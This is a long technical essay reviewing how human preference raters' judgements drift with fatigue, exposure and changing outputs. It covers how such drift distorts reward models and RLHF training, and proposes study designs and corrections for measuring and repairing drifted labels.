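1. The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer replies that validate the user's feelings without reservation.
2. Models trained on such preferences show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters, under different working conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
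4. On distressing prompts, affected models offer much more validation than practical advice or referrals to help.
5. On ambiguous safety prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, affected models more often offer support and less often refuse.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires data that companies keep private. The other four are about the models' replies, which have many possible causes. For instance, a company might have made its model warmer on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and say that linking the style to raters' distress would require direct evidence from raters or a controlled experiment.

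No such evidence supports the hypothesis so far. The evidence that annotation work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence about people who compare replies. The proposed pilot study would compare three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, to test whether the measures of emotional style work. It could not test the effect of human distress, because another language model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings used to train Tulu.

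To test the first prediction, companies would have to separate exposure to distressing content from time spent working, since both increase over a shift. They could compare raters who had worked equally long on distressing and neutral prompts. If those rating distressing prompts increasingly preferred sympathetic replies, that would suggest they had begun to give sympathy more weight. Perceptual adaptation could plausibly have the opposite effect, because after dozens of harrowing messages, another might seem less serious and a very sympathetic reply might seem excessive.

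### When the outputs change too

Companies often collect preference labels in several rounds and train a new model between them. By the second round, the raters have more experience and are judging different outputs. Suppose raters choose the more cautious of two replies 40% of the time in spring and 55% of the time in autumn. They may have come to value caution more, or the new model may have learned to be cautious without being unhelpful.

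Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend controlling for the model version and for changes in the guidelines. This works only if the versions overlap in time. If all the spring labels concern the old model and all the autumn labels concern the new one, no statistical adjustment can separate a change in the raters from a change in the model. Raters have to label some of the spring pairs again in autumn, as in trend rescoring. If they still choose the cautious response in 40% of those pairs, the new outputs probably explain the increase.

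A higher rate on the old pairs would show that the raters had changed, but not why, because they would now see those pairs among better replies. An answer that seemed adequate in spring might now seem careless next to those replies, or the raters might have raised their standards.

Bad outputs also tend to become rarer as models improve. If raters widen their categories in response, like the people in Levari and colleagues' experiments, they should flag more borderline replies in later rounds. They might also choose "much better" when the difference between replies is smaller. Suppose the share of pairs with a large difference in quality falls from 30% to 10%, but the share that raters label "much better" falls only from 30% to 20%. The developer would then underestimate how much the gap between outputs had narrowed. These predictions are inferences from other tasks.

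Criteria drift could produce the same labels for a better reason. Once obvious errors are gone, a rater may notice subtler ones and decide that they matter. She might be able to describe her new criterion, unlike a rater who hadn't noticed her category widening.

### What the data sets record

Finding drift in existing labels requires knowing who gave each label and when. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because researchers can use them to compare one person's ratings of similar prompts. They report that more widely used data sets lack the repeated items, alternative wordings or information about time that such an analysis needs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, however, write that timestamps are often available, but rater identities less reliably so. Both papers discuss data sets in general terms, so the information available probably depends on the data set.

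A researcher with both rater identities and timestamps could use long gaps between a rater's labels to estimate when each session began and how far into it the rater was. If she had only timestamps, she could see whether labels changed over the day across the whole workforce, but not whether individuals changed or different people came on shift. Identities without timestamps would let her compare raters but not put their labels in order.

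No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to use such records to measure fatigue or order effects in preference labelling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fatigue, culture, expertise and interface design among the things that make human preferences vary. The main task in the memory study took only about 30 minutes, so even a careful analysis of order effects in it could reveal little about how raters judge in their fourth hour of work.

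Timestamps also don't show what a rater did before she began labelling. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, data sets seldom record breaks, workload or earlier exposure to disturbing material. If a rater moderated violent videos all morning and compared replies in the afternoon, her first label after lunch would look in the data like the start of her working day.

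## What drift does to a reward model

A developer usually trains a reward model on all of a rater's labels, whether she was fresh or had been reading for hours. The reward model then learns a mixture of her early and late preferences. Even if only some of her labels change, a preference can weaken or reverse in the reward model, and training a language model against it can make the change much larger in what the language model writes.

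### Mixing labels from two states

In the earlier example, a rater preferred the more accurate output A to the warmer output B 57% of the time, a score gap of 0.30. After she swapped her weights for accuracy and warmth (1 and 0.5), she preferred A only 39% of the time, and the gap was 0.45 in B's favour. Suppose that a share f of the labels comes from this second, shifted state. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain, the reward model then learns from the average of the two probabilities, p₀ and p₁:

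$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,p_1$$

The table shows the score gaps that follow.

| Labels from the shifted state | A preferred | Fitted gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.4% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 51.9% | 0.08 |
| 40% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 48.2% | −0.07 |
| 100% | 38.9% | −0.45 |

When 30% of the labels come from the shifted state, A's lead is a quarter of its original size. The lead disappears when the share of shifted labels, f, reaches (p₀ − 0.5) / (p₀ − p₁) = 0.074 / 0.185, or about 40%. At 45%, the reward model scores B higher, even though most of the labels still come from the rater's original state.

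Close comparisons reverse first. If A had beaten B on accuracy by 2.0 instead of 0.7, A would have led by 1.6 before the swap and 0.2 after it, so no mixture could have put B ahead. A developer who tests a reward model only on easy pairs might therefore miss the drift.

The reward model also generalises from the pairs it was trained on. If it scores outputs by their accuracy and warmth, a 30% mixture gives it weights of roughly 0.85 and 0.65, which the rater never held. It applies these weights to every output, including kinds she labelled only while fresh.

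The result is different if the drift coincides with a topic. Suppose the rater sees coding questions in the morning and medical ones in the afternoon. The reward model has no information about the time of day, but it can distinguish medical questions from coding ones, so it may learn that warmth matters more in medicine. Shuffling the topics across the day would prevent this but wouldn't remove the shifted labels.

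These calculations don't depend on why the rater's choices changed, since adaptation could have produced the same labels. Fatigue does less damage if it only makes her answers random. If she answered at random 30% of the time, she would still choose A 55% of the time, and the gap would be 0.21 instead of 0.08.

### Why more labels may not help

Most data sets combine labels from many raters, so the raters' drift may cancel out. This depends on whether they drift in the same direction and at the same time.

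| Form of drift | Example | Effect of adding more labels | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and independent | Some raters come to value warmth more, others less | The average change approaches zero | Usually falls |
| One direction, independent | Each rater cares less about accuracy as her own shift goes on | The average change remains | Falls if raters label the same pair at different stages |
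| Shared | A distressing batch makes a whole team favour warmth | The average change remains if the new labels come from the same conditions | May stay the same |

Suppose the true preference rate for A is 57.4%, but shifted labels have lowered the average to 51.9%. With 100 independent labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the developer would probably not notice the shift. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, but the estimate is now very close to 51.9%, so the extra labels have made the developer more confident in the wrong number.

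As the developer adds raters, the average change shrinks towards zero only if the changes are random and independent. Even then, averaging can make strong preferences look weaker than they are. If half the raters prefer an output 95% of the time and the other half 75% of the time, the pooled rate is 85%, which implies a reward gap of 1.73, while the average of the two groups' gaps is 2.02.

When raters share conditions, each additional person also provides less new information. If n raters have deviations with a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent raters is

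$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Five raters with a correlation of ρ = 0.2 provide as much information as 2.8 independent raters. Two hundred provide as much as 4.9, and adding more can never raise this above 1/ρ, or five. A developer would therefore learn more from a few raters who work under different conditions than from hundreds more on the same team.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 workers in groups of 200. If each worker gives one label and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the workers' labels estimate the average about as precisely as labels from 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative because nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters. The correlation affects only how precisely the developer can estimate the average. If 20% of labels come from raters in a state that raises a preference by 15 percentage points, the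 average rises by 3 points whether or not the raters are correlated.

Companies often check label quality by measuring how often raters agree, but this can miss shared drift. Suppose two raters independently choose the more accurate of two replies 80% of the time. Their choices match in 68% of cases. If both drift until they choose the more accurate reply only 20% of the time, their choices still match in 68% of cases. If only one drifts that far, agreement falls to 32%.

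Agreement checks are more useful when raters label the same item at different times. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that annotators disagreed more about a tweet when more time had passed between their labels, as we would expect if their standards were changing. But lower agreement doesn't show which labels are better.

There is also some evidence that agreement is a poor filter for training data. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), 50 people compared each pair of movements by a simulated walking figure. Training only on pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully improve how the figure moved. The experiment did not test for drift, and judging movement is very different from judging text.

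### How training enlarges the error

When developers use a reward model to train another model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. For the ideal result of this training, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives output y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model's probability, r is the reward score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If drift changes the score gap between two outputs by Δr, the odds of the first over the second are multiplied by exp(Δr/λ). A weaker penalty moves this factor further from 1.

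Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, and λ is 0.1. With the original gap of 0.30, the trained model produces A about 20 times as often as B. When 30% of the labels come from the shifted state, that ratio falls to 2.1. When half do, the model produces B about twice as often as A.

A fall in the raters' preference for A from 57% to 52% therefore lowers A's share of these two outputs from 95% to 68%. Most of the exaggeration was there before the drift, since a 57% preference had already become a 95% share. Training strengthens every preference in the reward model, mistaken or not. The formula describes an ideal optimum, so real training may change the outputs by more or less than this.

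The formula assumes that the scores are fixed and that training only favours outputs with higher scores. In practice, training can also lead the model to produce outputs unlike any that raters labelled, and the reward model may be badly wrong about these. The reward score then keeps rising while the quality of the outputs falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied whether repeated rounds of labelling solve this problem. A large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of outputs from the latest language model, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels and used them to train the language model again. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when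 two models give every output the same probability.

After one round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After later rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences, but improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Combining the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

Starting each round from the original model was the safest choice. When the researchers instead continued from the latest model, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. If the same is true of models trained on drifted labels, the developer might have to return to an earlier model as well as correct the labels.

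The gold model's preferences never changed, so these errors arose without any rater drift. New rounds helped because they provided correct labels for the kinds of output the reward model had judged badly. If human raters had drifted, the new labels could have reintroduced the same error. Combining all rounds would also have mixed labels from different rater states, so the developer would have had to choose between more data and more consistent data.

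Human labels can become less useful in later rounds even without drift. In Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, labels based on the majority of 50 people worked as well as computer-generated ones until the last of ten rounds. During the training that followed, the figures trained on human labels fell behind. They scored 0.61 for standing, 0.80 for walking and 0.53 for running, where 1 matches training on the true reward. The figures trained on computer-generated labels scored 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60. The researchers think the movements had become so similar that people found them too hard to compare. A developer who saw the same pattern with text might wrongly attribute it to rater drift.

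Drift could also interact with repeated training, because each new model changes what raters read. If the outputs become warmer, raters may adapt and notice warmth less, which would reduce its influence on the next round. Or they may come to expect warmth and penalise replies that lack it, which would push the next model to be even warmer. These effects are speculative, and simulations with a fixed labeller cannot show whether either occurs.

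### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers usually test how well training copes with bad labels by swapping the preferred and rejected outputs in a random share of pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as a standard protocol. It resembles only the random and independent form of drift. If the researchers swap a share q of the labels, a preference rate of p becomes

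$$p' = 0.5 + (1 - 2q)(p - 0.5)$$

With 20% of labels swapped, the 57.4% preference for A becomes 54.5%. A is still preferred as long as q is below 50%. This matches *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), in which random swaps at first had little effect on how often reward models chose the right output. As the noise increased, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, but their choices were usually still correct.

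Errors that consistently favour one kind of reply can be far more harmful than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared swapping preference labels at random with swapping them based on reply length, which created a bias towards shorter replies. They trained a small language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. They measured how often the model's implied scores correctly ranked the two replies in a test pair.

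| Swap rate | Accuracy with random swaps | Accuracy with length-dependent swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by one point, whereas length-dependent swaps at the same rate left it barely above chance. The effect of the length-dependent swaps is surprisingly large, perhaps because the model had relied heavily on length. Raising the rate to 40% did not lower accuracy further, so we cannot tell from these figures how accuracy would change with smaller amounts of drift. The length-dependent condition is still the closest of these tests to a changed weighting, because its labels are wrong in the way they would be if raters had come to prefer shorter responses.

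Dr.DPO, a method designed to cope with noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO when 20% or more of the labels had length-dependent swaps, and its accuracy fell to 44.9% at 40%. Cho and colleagues' method did better. It checks how much a small, unfavourable change to the model weakens each preference, then gives less influence to the preferences that weaken most. In a test with 20% random swaps, 30.1% of labels were swapped in the fifth of pairs with the least influence, compared with 16.9% in the fifth with the most. The method therefore finds some of the swapped labels, but about 70% of the pairs in the fifth with the least influence had their original labels.

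In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) seemed to find the opposite, that systematic errors do less harm than random ones. They trained a reward model on labels from a seven-point scale, which ran from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. With clean labels, the model's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3%. It stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% when they moved labels by one point, but fell to 75.7% when they replaced half the labels with random ones.

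But this "systematic shift" has no overall direction, because each affected label was equally likely to move up or down. A one-point move could also at most turn a slight preference into a tie, not reverse it. The result suggests that reward models can tolerate raters who are inconsistent about how strong their preferences are, but it does not show what would happen if all the raters moved towards warmth or brevity. The amount of noise also does not fully explain the variation in test scores, since accuracy was higher when every label moved than when none did.

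Random swaps are also unrealistic because some pairs are much easier to mislabel than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a common set of human comparisons, are noisy, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. Any such estimate depends on what counts as the right answer, and a high error rate does not show that the errors favour one kind of reply. But drift would probably also affect some pairs more than others. A rater whose threshold for harm has moved should change her labels more often for borderline replies than for cake recipes, so a test that swaps both equally often would be misleading.

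### Training on preferences that change

Instead of treating later labels as noise, a developer can let the model of preferences change over time. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son and colleagues propose non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which uses a Bradley–Terry model whose scores depend on time. The aim is to learn the preferences at the present step, T, so a label from an earlier step, t, receives a weight of

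$$\gamma^{T-t-1}$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label counts about half as much as the newest ones after 14 steps.

The method requires a timestamp for each label. The theory behind it also requires a known upper limit on the total change in preferences, but that change can be sudden or gradual and can have any cause. This flexibility makes the paper's error bound shrink more slowly as labels are added. For a simplified type of model, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, while comparable bounds for fixed preferences shrink with the square root. Halving the bound would therefore take 16 times as many labels, instead of four times as many.

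All the drift in the experiments was simulated. In one, the preferences came from real survey answers and shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, though no respondent had changed their mind. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that did not account for time. In another experiment, one reward model labelled the early pairs and another labelled the later ones. NS-DPO did up to about 20 percentage points better than ordinary methods when the two models' labels differed on most pairs and the switch came late. When there was no drift, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

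These results show that the method can recover recent preferences, but this is useful only if those are the right ones to learn. Suppose the labels for A and B cover 100 equal steps, and the rater is in the shifted state for the last 30. With γ = 0.95, the shifted labels get 79% of the total weight, and the fitted gap is 0.29 in B's favour. If she now values warmth more for good reasons, this is much closer to her preference than the unweighted gap of 0.08 in A's favour. If she was distressed, the weighting makes the fit worse, because the unweighted gap only understates her preference for A, while the weighted gap reverses it.

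Giving older labels less weight would also do little about drift that repeats every day. If a rater's labelling shifts each afternoon and recovers overnight, every day contains the same mixture of drifted and undrifted labels, so the newest day is no better than the others. The developer would have to weight labels by their position within the session instead, and would need a reason to prefer the early ones.

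Other methods protect old preferences more strongly. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, describes two, CPPO and COPR, that add terms to the training to preserve what the model learned before. A third, LifeAlign, stores earlier preferences in a longer-term memory. The survey also discusses whether basic safety rules should take priority over new preference data. Giving them priority could stop raters who had become used to dangerous replies from gradually making a model more permissive, but it would not affect drift in how raters weigh accuracy against warmth.

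*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes giving a model examples of someone's preferences and letting it infer the reward from them, so the developer does not have to retrain it whenever those preferences change. Its theoretical analysis finds that response times help identify the reward. This makes sense because a faster choice often indicates a clearer preference. But, as in the experiments on perception, response times might not show why a preference changed.

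*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real rather than simulated changes in people's choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and the analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

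The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. With a Bradley–Terry model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Part of this difference would arise without any drift, because inconsistent answers are harder to predict. Models trained on one session and tested on later ones give better evidence of real change, because purely random answers should be equally hard to predict however many comparisons have passed since training. For the least stable group, errors increased with the number of comparisons since training in three of four such tests, and the fourth narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

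Even the most stable group came to rely more on the features they thought most important as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that methods such as NS-DPO, which give recent choices more weight, suit considered changes, while methods designed for noisy labels suit arbitrary ones. They could not tell from their data which kind of change had occurred, because the participants' choices did not reveal their reasons.

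## How to tell the causes apart and what to do with the labels

The people who chose between kidney patients changed their answers, but their records did not show why. A labelling company can learn more because it decides what its raters see, when they see it and what else to ask them. With this control, a two-day study could separate several causes of drift, although it would struggle to distinguish perceptual adaptation from a criterion shift.

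### A two-day study

| Stage | What the rater does | What the stage tests |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, start | Compares 30 test pairs in her own random order | Her starting point |
| Day 1, middle | Works for three hours; for half the raters, pairs with a harmful reply fall from 30% to 5% | Effect of the mix |
| Day 1, end | Sees ten test pairs again without notice | Change within the session |
| Next hour | Rests, or keeps working with the original mix | Tiredness or exposure |
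| After that hour | Sees ten other test pairs again | Recovery |
| Day 2, start | Sees the last ten again, then discusses her changes | Whether changes last and whether she endorses them |

The company should randomly assign which raters get which mix, which raters rest, and which test pairs return at each stage. If it chose the test pairs by their first label, corrections of earlier mistakes could look like drift, as can happen in trend rescoring.

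A rater who judges the same pair twice in a day may change her choice because it is later in the day or because she has read the pair before. To separate these effects, the company can add reference pairs that each rater sees only once, showing each pair to half the raters at the start of the day and to the other half at the end. If the raters who see the pairs at the end choose cautious replies more often, rereading cannot be the reason.

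Raters may also recognise a pair and repeat their old answer, which would hide drift. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), an expert annotated the same ancient myths three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months to keep memory effects small. A company that wants to measure change within a day can't wait that long. It can swap the two outputs' positions and show about 90 other pairs before repeating one, but a finding of no change will still be less convincing than a finding of change.

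Pairs of identical outputs can serve as attention checks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included some in its similarity task, and in one round annotators gave them the top score of 5 in 15 of 16 judgements. In a preference task, raters should call such a pair a tie or, if they have to choose, pick each side about equally often.

*Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BT.500, describes a precedent for varying the mix. In one experiment, four laboratories placed the same test pictures among mostly slight or mostly severe distortions. The pictures tended to get lower ratings among slight distortions and higher ratings among severe ones. The effect was strongest when viewers graded how far a picture fell short of a reference, but it also appeared when they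 compared pictures. It did not appear when viewers scored both the reference and the test picture on a continuous scale and the researchers used the difference between the two scores.

A changing mix may therefore still affect a company's labels even if it collects pairwise choices. But the evidence concerns compressed television pictures, and the mix could have changed how large a difference viewers reported without changing which picture they preferred.

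The study should reduce harmful material rather than increase it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that experiments that put raters under stress would need ethical review because they could retraumatise people.

### What each cause predicts

The company should also ask a random subset of raters extra questions, such as whether a single reply is harmful, how menacing it reads and which of two replies is warmer. Only a subset should get these questions because the questions could draw raters' attention to qualities they would otherwise ignore.

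| Cause | After rest or a return to the original mix | Unrelated items | Single ratings and choices | After feedback | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual adaptation | Usually fades | Little change | Ratings shift; choices shift if the apparent gap changes | Answers may move while impressions stay | "It reads worse" |
| Criterion shift | May fade | Little change, unless the same label applies | Ratings shift; choices shift only if the threshold affects them | Moves | Often none |
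| Temporary changed weighting | Fades | Changes if the same qualities compete | Close choices may reverse | May move | Names a different quality |
| Changed values | Lasts | Changes if the same qualities compete | Close choices may reverse | Rater may comply but still disagree | Defends the new label |
| Response bias | May last | Changes if the answer format is the same | Follows a button or side | Moves if rewards change | Unrelated to content |
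| Fatigue | Improves with rest | Gets worse on any demanding task | Both become less consistent | Little lasting help | Brief or vague |

Few of these predictions are firm. Swapping the outputs' positions will reveal a preference for one side of the screen. Under the Bradley–Terry model, neither random answering nor an equal shift in both scores can reverse a rater's usual preference. If labels on repeated pairs stay the same while the overall rate changes, new outputs are a likely explanation, unless raters are just remembering their answers. Changed values last by definition.

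Recovery is much easier to misread. Adaptation, tiredness and a temporary mood can all fade overnight, so a rater who is back to normal in the morning could have had any of them. This is why half the raters keep working with the original mix while the others rest. If only those who rest recover, tiredness or mood is a more likely cause than the changed mix. If both groups recover, the changed mix is more likely, since those who kept working didn't rest. If neither recovers, the change may be lasting, or an hour may have been too short.

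Even if the mix of replies clearly affected the labels, that would not show whether the replies looked different to the raters. Asking raters which of two replies is warmer can help separate perceptual adaptation from a change in how much weight they give warmth. Asking how menacing a reply reads is less useful because the answer also involves judgement.

Longer runs of the same answer can be a sign of tiredness. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that runs of at least five identical labels became more common in later batches, mostly for two of the three annotators and in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. But run length also depends on how often a rater gives each answer. If her flags come in random order, the average run is 2.4 labels when she flags 30% of replies and 5.6 when she flags 10%, even if she is alert. The company can avoid this problem by measuring runs of left or right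 choices instead. If the replies are placed at random, she should choose left about half the time whatever she prefers, so the average run should stay near 2.0. Longer runs then suggest inattention or a habit.

On the second day, the company can show a rater her early and late labels without saying which is which. If she favours the late ones, she may be judging the pairs a third time in the same state as when she made the late labels. Her reasons are more useful if they predict her later choices. For example, if she says she now rejects any answer about chemicals that lacks a warning, her choices on new pairs should follow that rule.

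### How many repeats the study needs

Suppose that 20% of repeated pairs get a different label. Without drift, about half of these changes should be towards the more cautious reply and half away from it. McNemar's test compares the two directions. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all repeats that change in each direction, the approximate number of repeats needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_1+p_2} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

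The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a two-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of finding the imbalance. With p₁ = 0.14 and p₂ = 0.06, the numerator is about 1.55 and the denominator is 0.0064, so the study needs 243 repeats. The label would change in about 49 of them, 34 towards caution and 15 away from it.

| Change towards caution | Change away from caution | Net shift | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
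| 14% | 6% | 8 points | 243 |
| 12% | 8% | 4 points | 979 |
| 20% | 12% | 8 points | 391 |

The last row may be more realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, after three days, people did not prefer the same reply again in 32% of comparisons, although some of those answers may have been ties. A study sized for a 20% change rate could therefore be too small.

The formula also assumes that repeats are independent, but ten repeats from one rater will probably resemble one another. If their correlation is 0.05, the company needs 1.45 times as many, or about 353 repeats from 36 raters. Detecting an 8-point difference in drift between the two mixes would take about 483 independent repeats in each group. With the same correlation, the company would need 70 raters per group, or 140 in total. Comparing rest with continued work only among raters whose mix changed would double that total.

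Even 80 hidden repeats per annotator, the number in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study of "rather than", are too few to diagnose one person. If 16 of the 80 labels change, the result is statistically significant only if at least 13 of them change in one direction. A rater whose changes each have a 70% chance of going one way would produce a split that uneven in that direction only about a quarter of the time. Averages across raters can also hide drift in opposite directions, so the company should check whether individual shifts vary more than chance would predict.

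Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even small sets of repeated items are useful, though they say the minimum number is not yet known. That number depends on the purpose, since eighty repeats are enough to estimate a 20% change rate to within about nine percentage points but often too few to show the direction of the change.

### Correcting, keeping or discarding the labels

If the outputs changed and the rater didn't, the labels need no correction. If the mix of outputs caused the drift, the company can reorder future work to keep the mix steady. When bad outputs become rare because the model has improved, it can keep a few extreme examples in the queue. ITU recommends something similar, called anchoring, because most of its rating methods are sensitive to the range of pictures people see. The company can tell raters which examples are extreme or mix them in without comment. For harmful text,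 this places a burden on raters, who would have to read disturbing replies just to keep their standard in place.

Reordering cannot repair labels the company already has. If it knows when each rater labelled each pair, it can model time instead. One option is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for the quality that seems to drift:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A-r_B+\delta_j(t)(k_A-k_B))}}$$

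Here k measures how cautious an output is, and δ is the extra weight that rater j gives to caution at time t. Suppose a refusal scores one point higher for caution than a borderline reply. If a rater prefers the borderline reply 70% of the time in the first hour and 50% in the fourth, δ has risen by 0.85. The corrected preference is 70% if δ is set to zero in the first hour, or 50% if it is set to zero in the fourth. The model can estimate the change in δ between the two hours, but the company has to decide which hour represents the right standard.

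Drift may not be steady either. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studied people who each labelled 200 small photographs. One annotator was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered, despite passing eight of ten attention checks. The researchers chose these annotators because their accuracy drifted, so the examples do not show how common drift is. Their accuracy was also easier to measure than a preference rater's would be, because photographs of objects have correct labels.

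Discarding labels makes sense when a rater has stopped reading, because those labels contain little information about the outputs. If she is only somewhat tired, removing the last hour of every four-hour session would throw away a quarter of the data and increase standard errors by about 15%. It could also leave almost no labels on a topic that raters usually handle late in the day.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of robot behaviour, keeps more data by giving unreliable participants less weight instead of excluding them. Each participant sees the same 20 of 1,800 scenarios twice, and their weight is the share of their decisions about possible actions that stay the same. This can overstate a participant's reliability. Someone who chooses one of six actions and then switches to another has still made the same decision about the other four, so their consistency is 67%. The method would also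 give less weight to someone who changed their mind for a good reason.

Screening rules can have a similar problem. The ITU's rule for small panels of non-expert viewers usually counts a score as unusual if it is more than two standard deviations from the average for that picture. It rejects a viewer if more than 5% of their scores are unusual and the high and low ones are fairly evenly balanced. Someone with 15 unusually high scores out of 200 passes because they are consistently generous, but someone with eight unusually high scores early on and seven unusually low ones later fails, as a careless viewer would. A company that adopted this rule could therefore remove people who drift without learning that they had drifted.

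If a rater has changed how she weighs the qualities of a response and can explain why, the company can ask her to reconsider some of her early labels. It should keep the originals alongside the revisions, with dates and reasons. It can then train on the labels that reflect whichever standard it needs, and check later whether the change lasted.

None of these repairs is certain to produce a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear how filtering or weighting raters by consistency affects reward models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that if the same affected raters label both the training data and the test data, the test will not reveal the bias the two sets share. A company could test its correction on labels from rested raters who had not seen the earlier batches, though those labels would not automatically be correct either.

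### What calibration can erase

Calibration usually means giving raters examples with agreed answers and telling them when their labels differ. It is useful when the labelling rules have a definite meaning. If a company defines a reply as harmful only when it gives usable instructions for causing injury, a rater who has started to flag safety warnings needs to know that she is misapplying the rule.

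Interviewing raters can also help with a problem that hidden repeats miss. A rater who has always taken "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" may label consistently while judging something other than what the company intended. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters in interviews how they understand such terms. The rater's misunderstanding is not drift, even if the interview leads to a correction.

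For questions of taste or value, calibration can defeat the purpose of asking people. If a company trains raters to prefer the answers its designers prefer, agreement will rise, but the labels will contain less information about what raters think. A rater who has gradually concluded that warm answers often hide important facts may go back to choosing them to keep her job. The drift would seem to disappear from her labels, even though she still held that view.

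Feedback also moves people's thresholds in experiments, so a successful calibration is little evidence of what caused the original change. A company that wants to know the cause should therefore measure drift before correcting it. On contested questions, it could ask raters for their reasons before revealing its own answer, and let them record disagreement separately from the label the guidelines require. This takes more time, but it is needed only for the small share of pairs that test the disputed point.

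### How long a session should be

BT.500 recommends that viewing sessions last no more than half an hour. The first session should start with about five practice presentations and later ones with three, and researchers should leave all of these out of the results. BT.500 also recommends random orders that balance out tiredness and adaptation across sessions, with some presentations repeated to check consistency. ITU updated BT.500 in 2023 and approved a new edition of a related recommendation, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, in July 2026.

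The half-hour limit is for pictures, and the passage that sets it cites no supporting study. Applied literally to preference labelling, it would allow a rater who takes two minutes per pair only 15 comparisons in a session, three of them practice. The recommendations to use practice items, balanced orders and repeats are easier to adopt, because they make sense for any task in which people's judgements may change.

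Annotation projects set very different limits on daily work. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 Bangla memes, annotators worked six to seven hours a day in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes away from the material. The project capped the work at roughly 40 to 50 memes a day because annotators in a trial phase reported that, beyond that number, they became less attentive and found sarcasm and offensiveness harder to judge. Those reports are a sensible reason for caution, but the project did not base the limit on measured changes in the labels.

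*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender* (2025) found no values in its literature review for how fatigue affects performance in specific tasks, so its simulation assumes that annotators may begin to tire after 50 annotations in six hours of work.

There is also evidence against strict limits. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the quality of crowd workers' labels stayed consistent throughout their time on a task, contrary to expectations based on fatigue research. But crowd workers can usually stop or switch tasks when they feel tired, as the paper notes, and raters on fixed shifts may not be able to. A rater's preferences can also change while label quality stays stable, since the rater can remain careful while giving more and more weight to caution.

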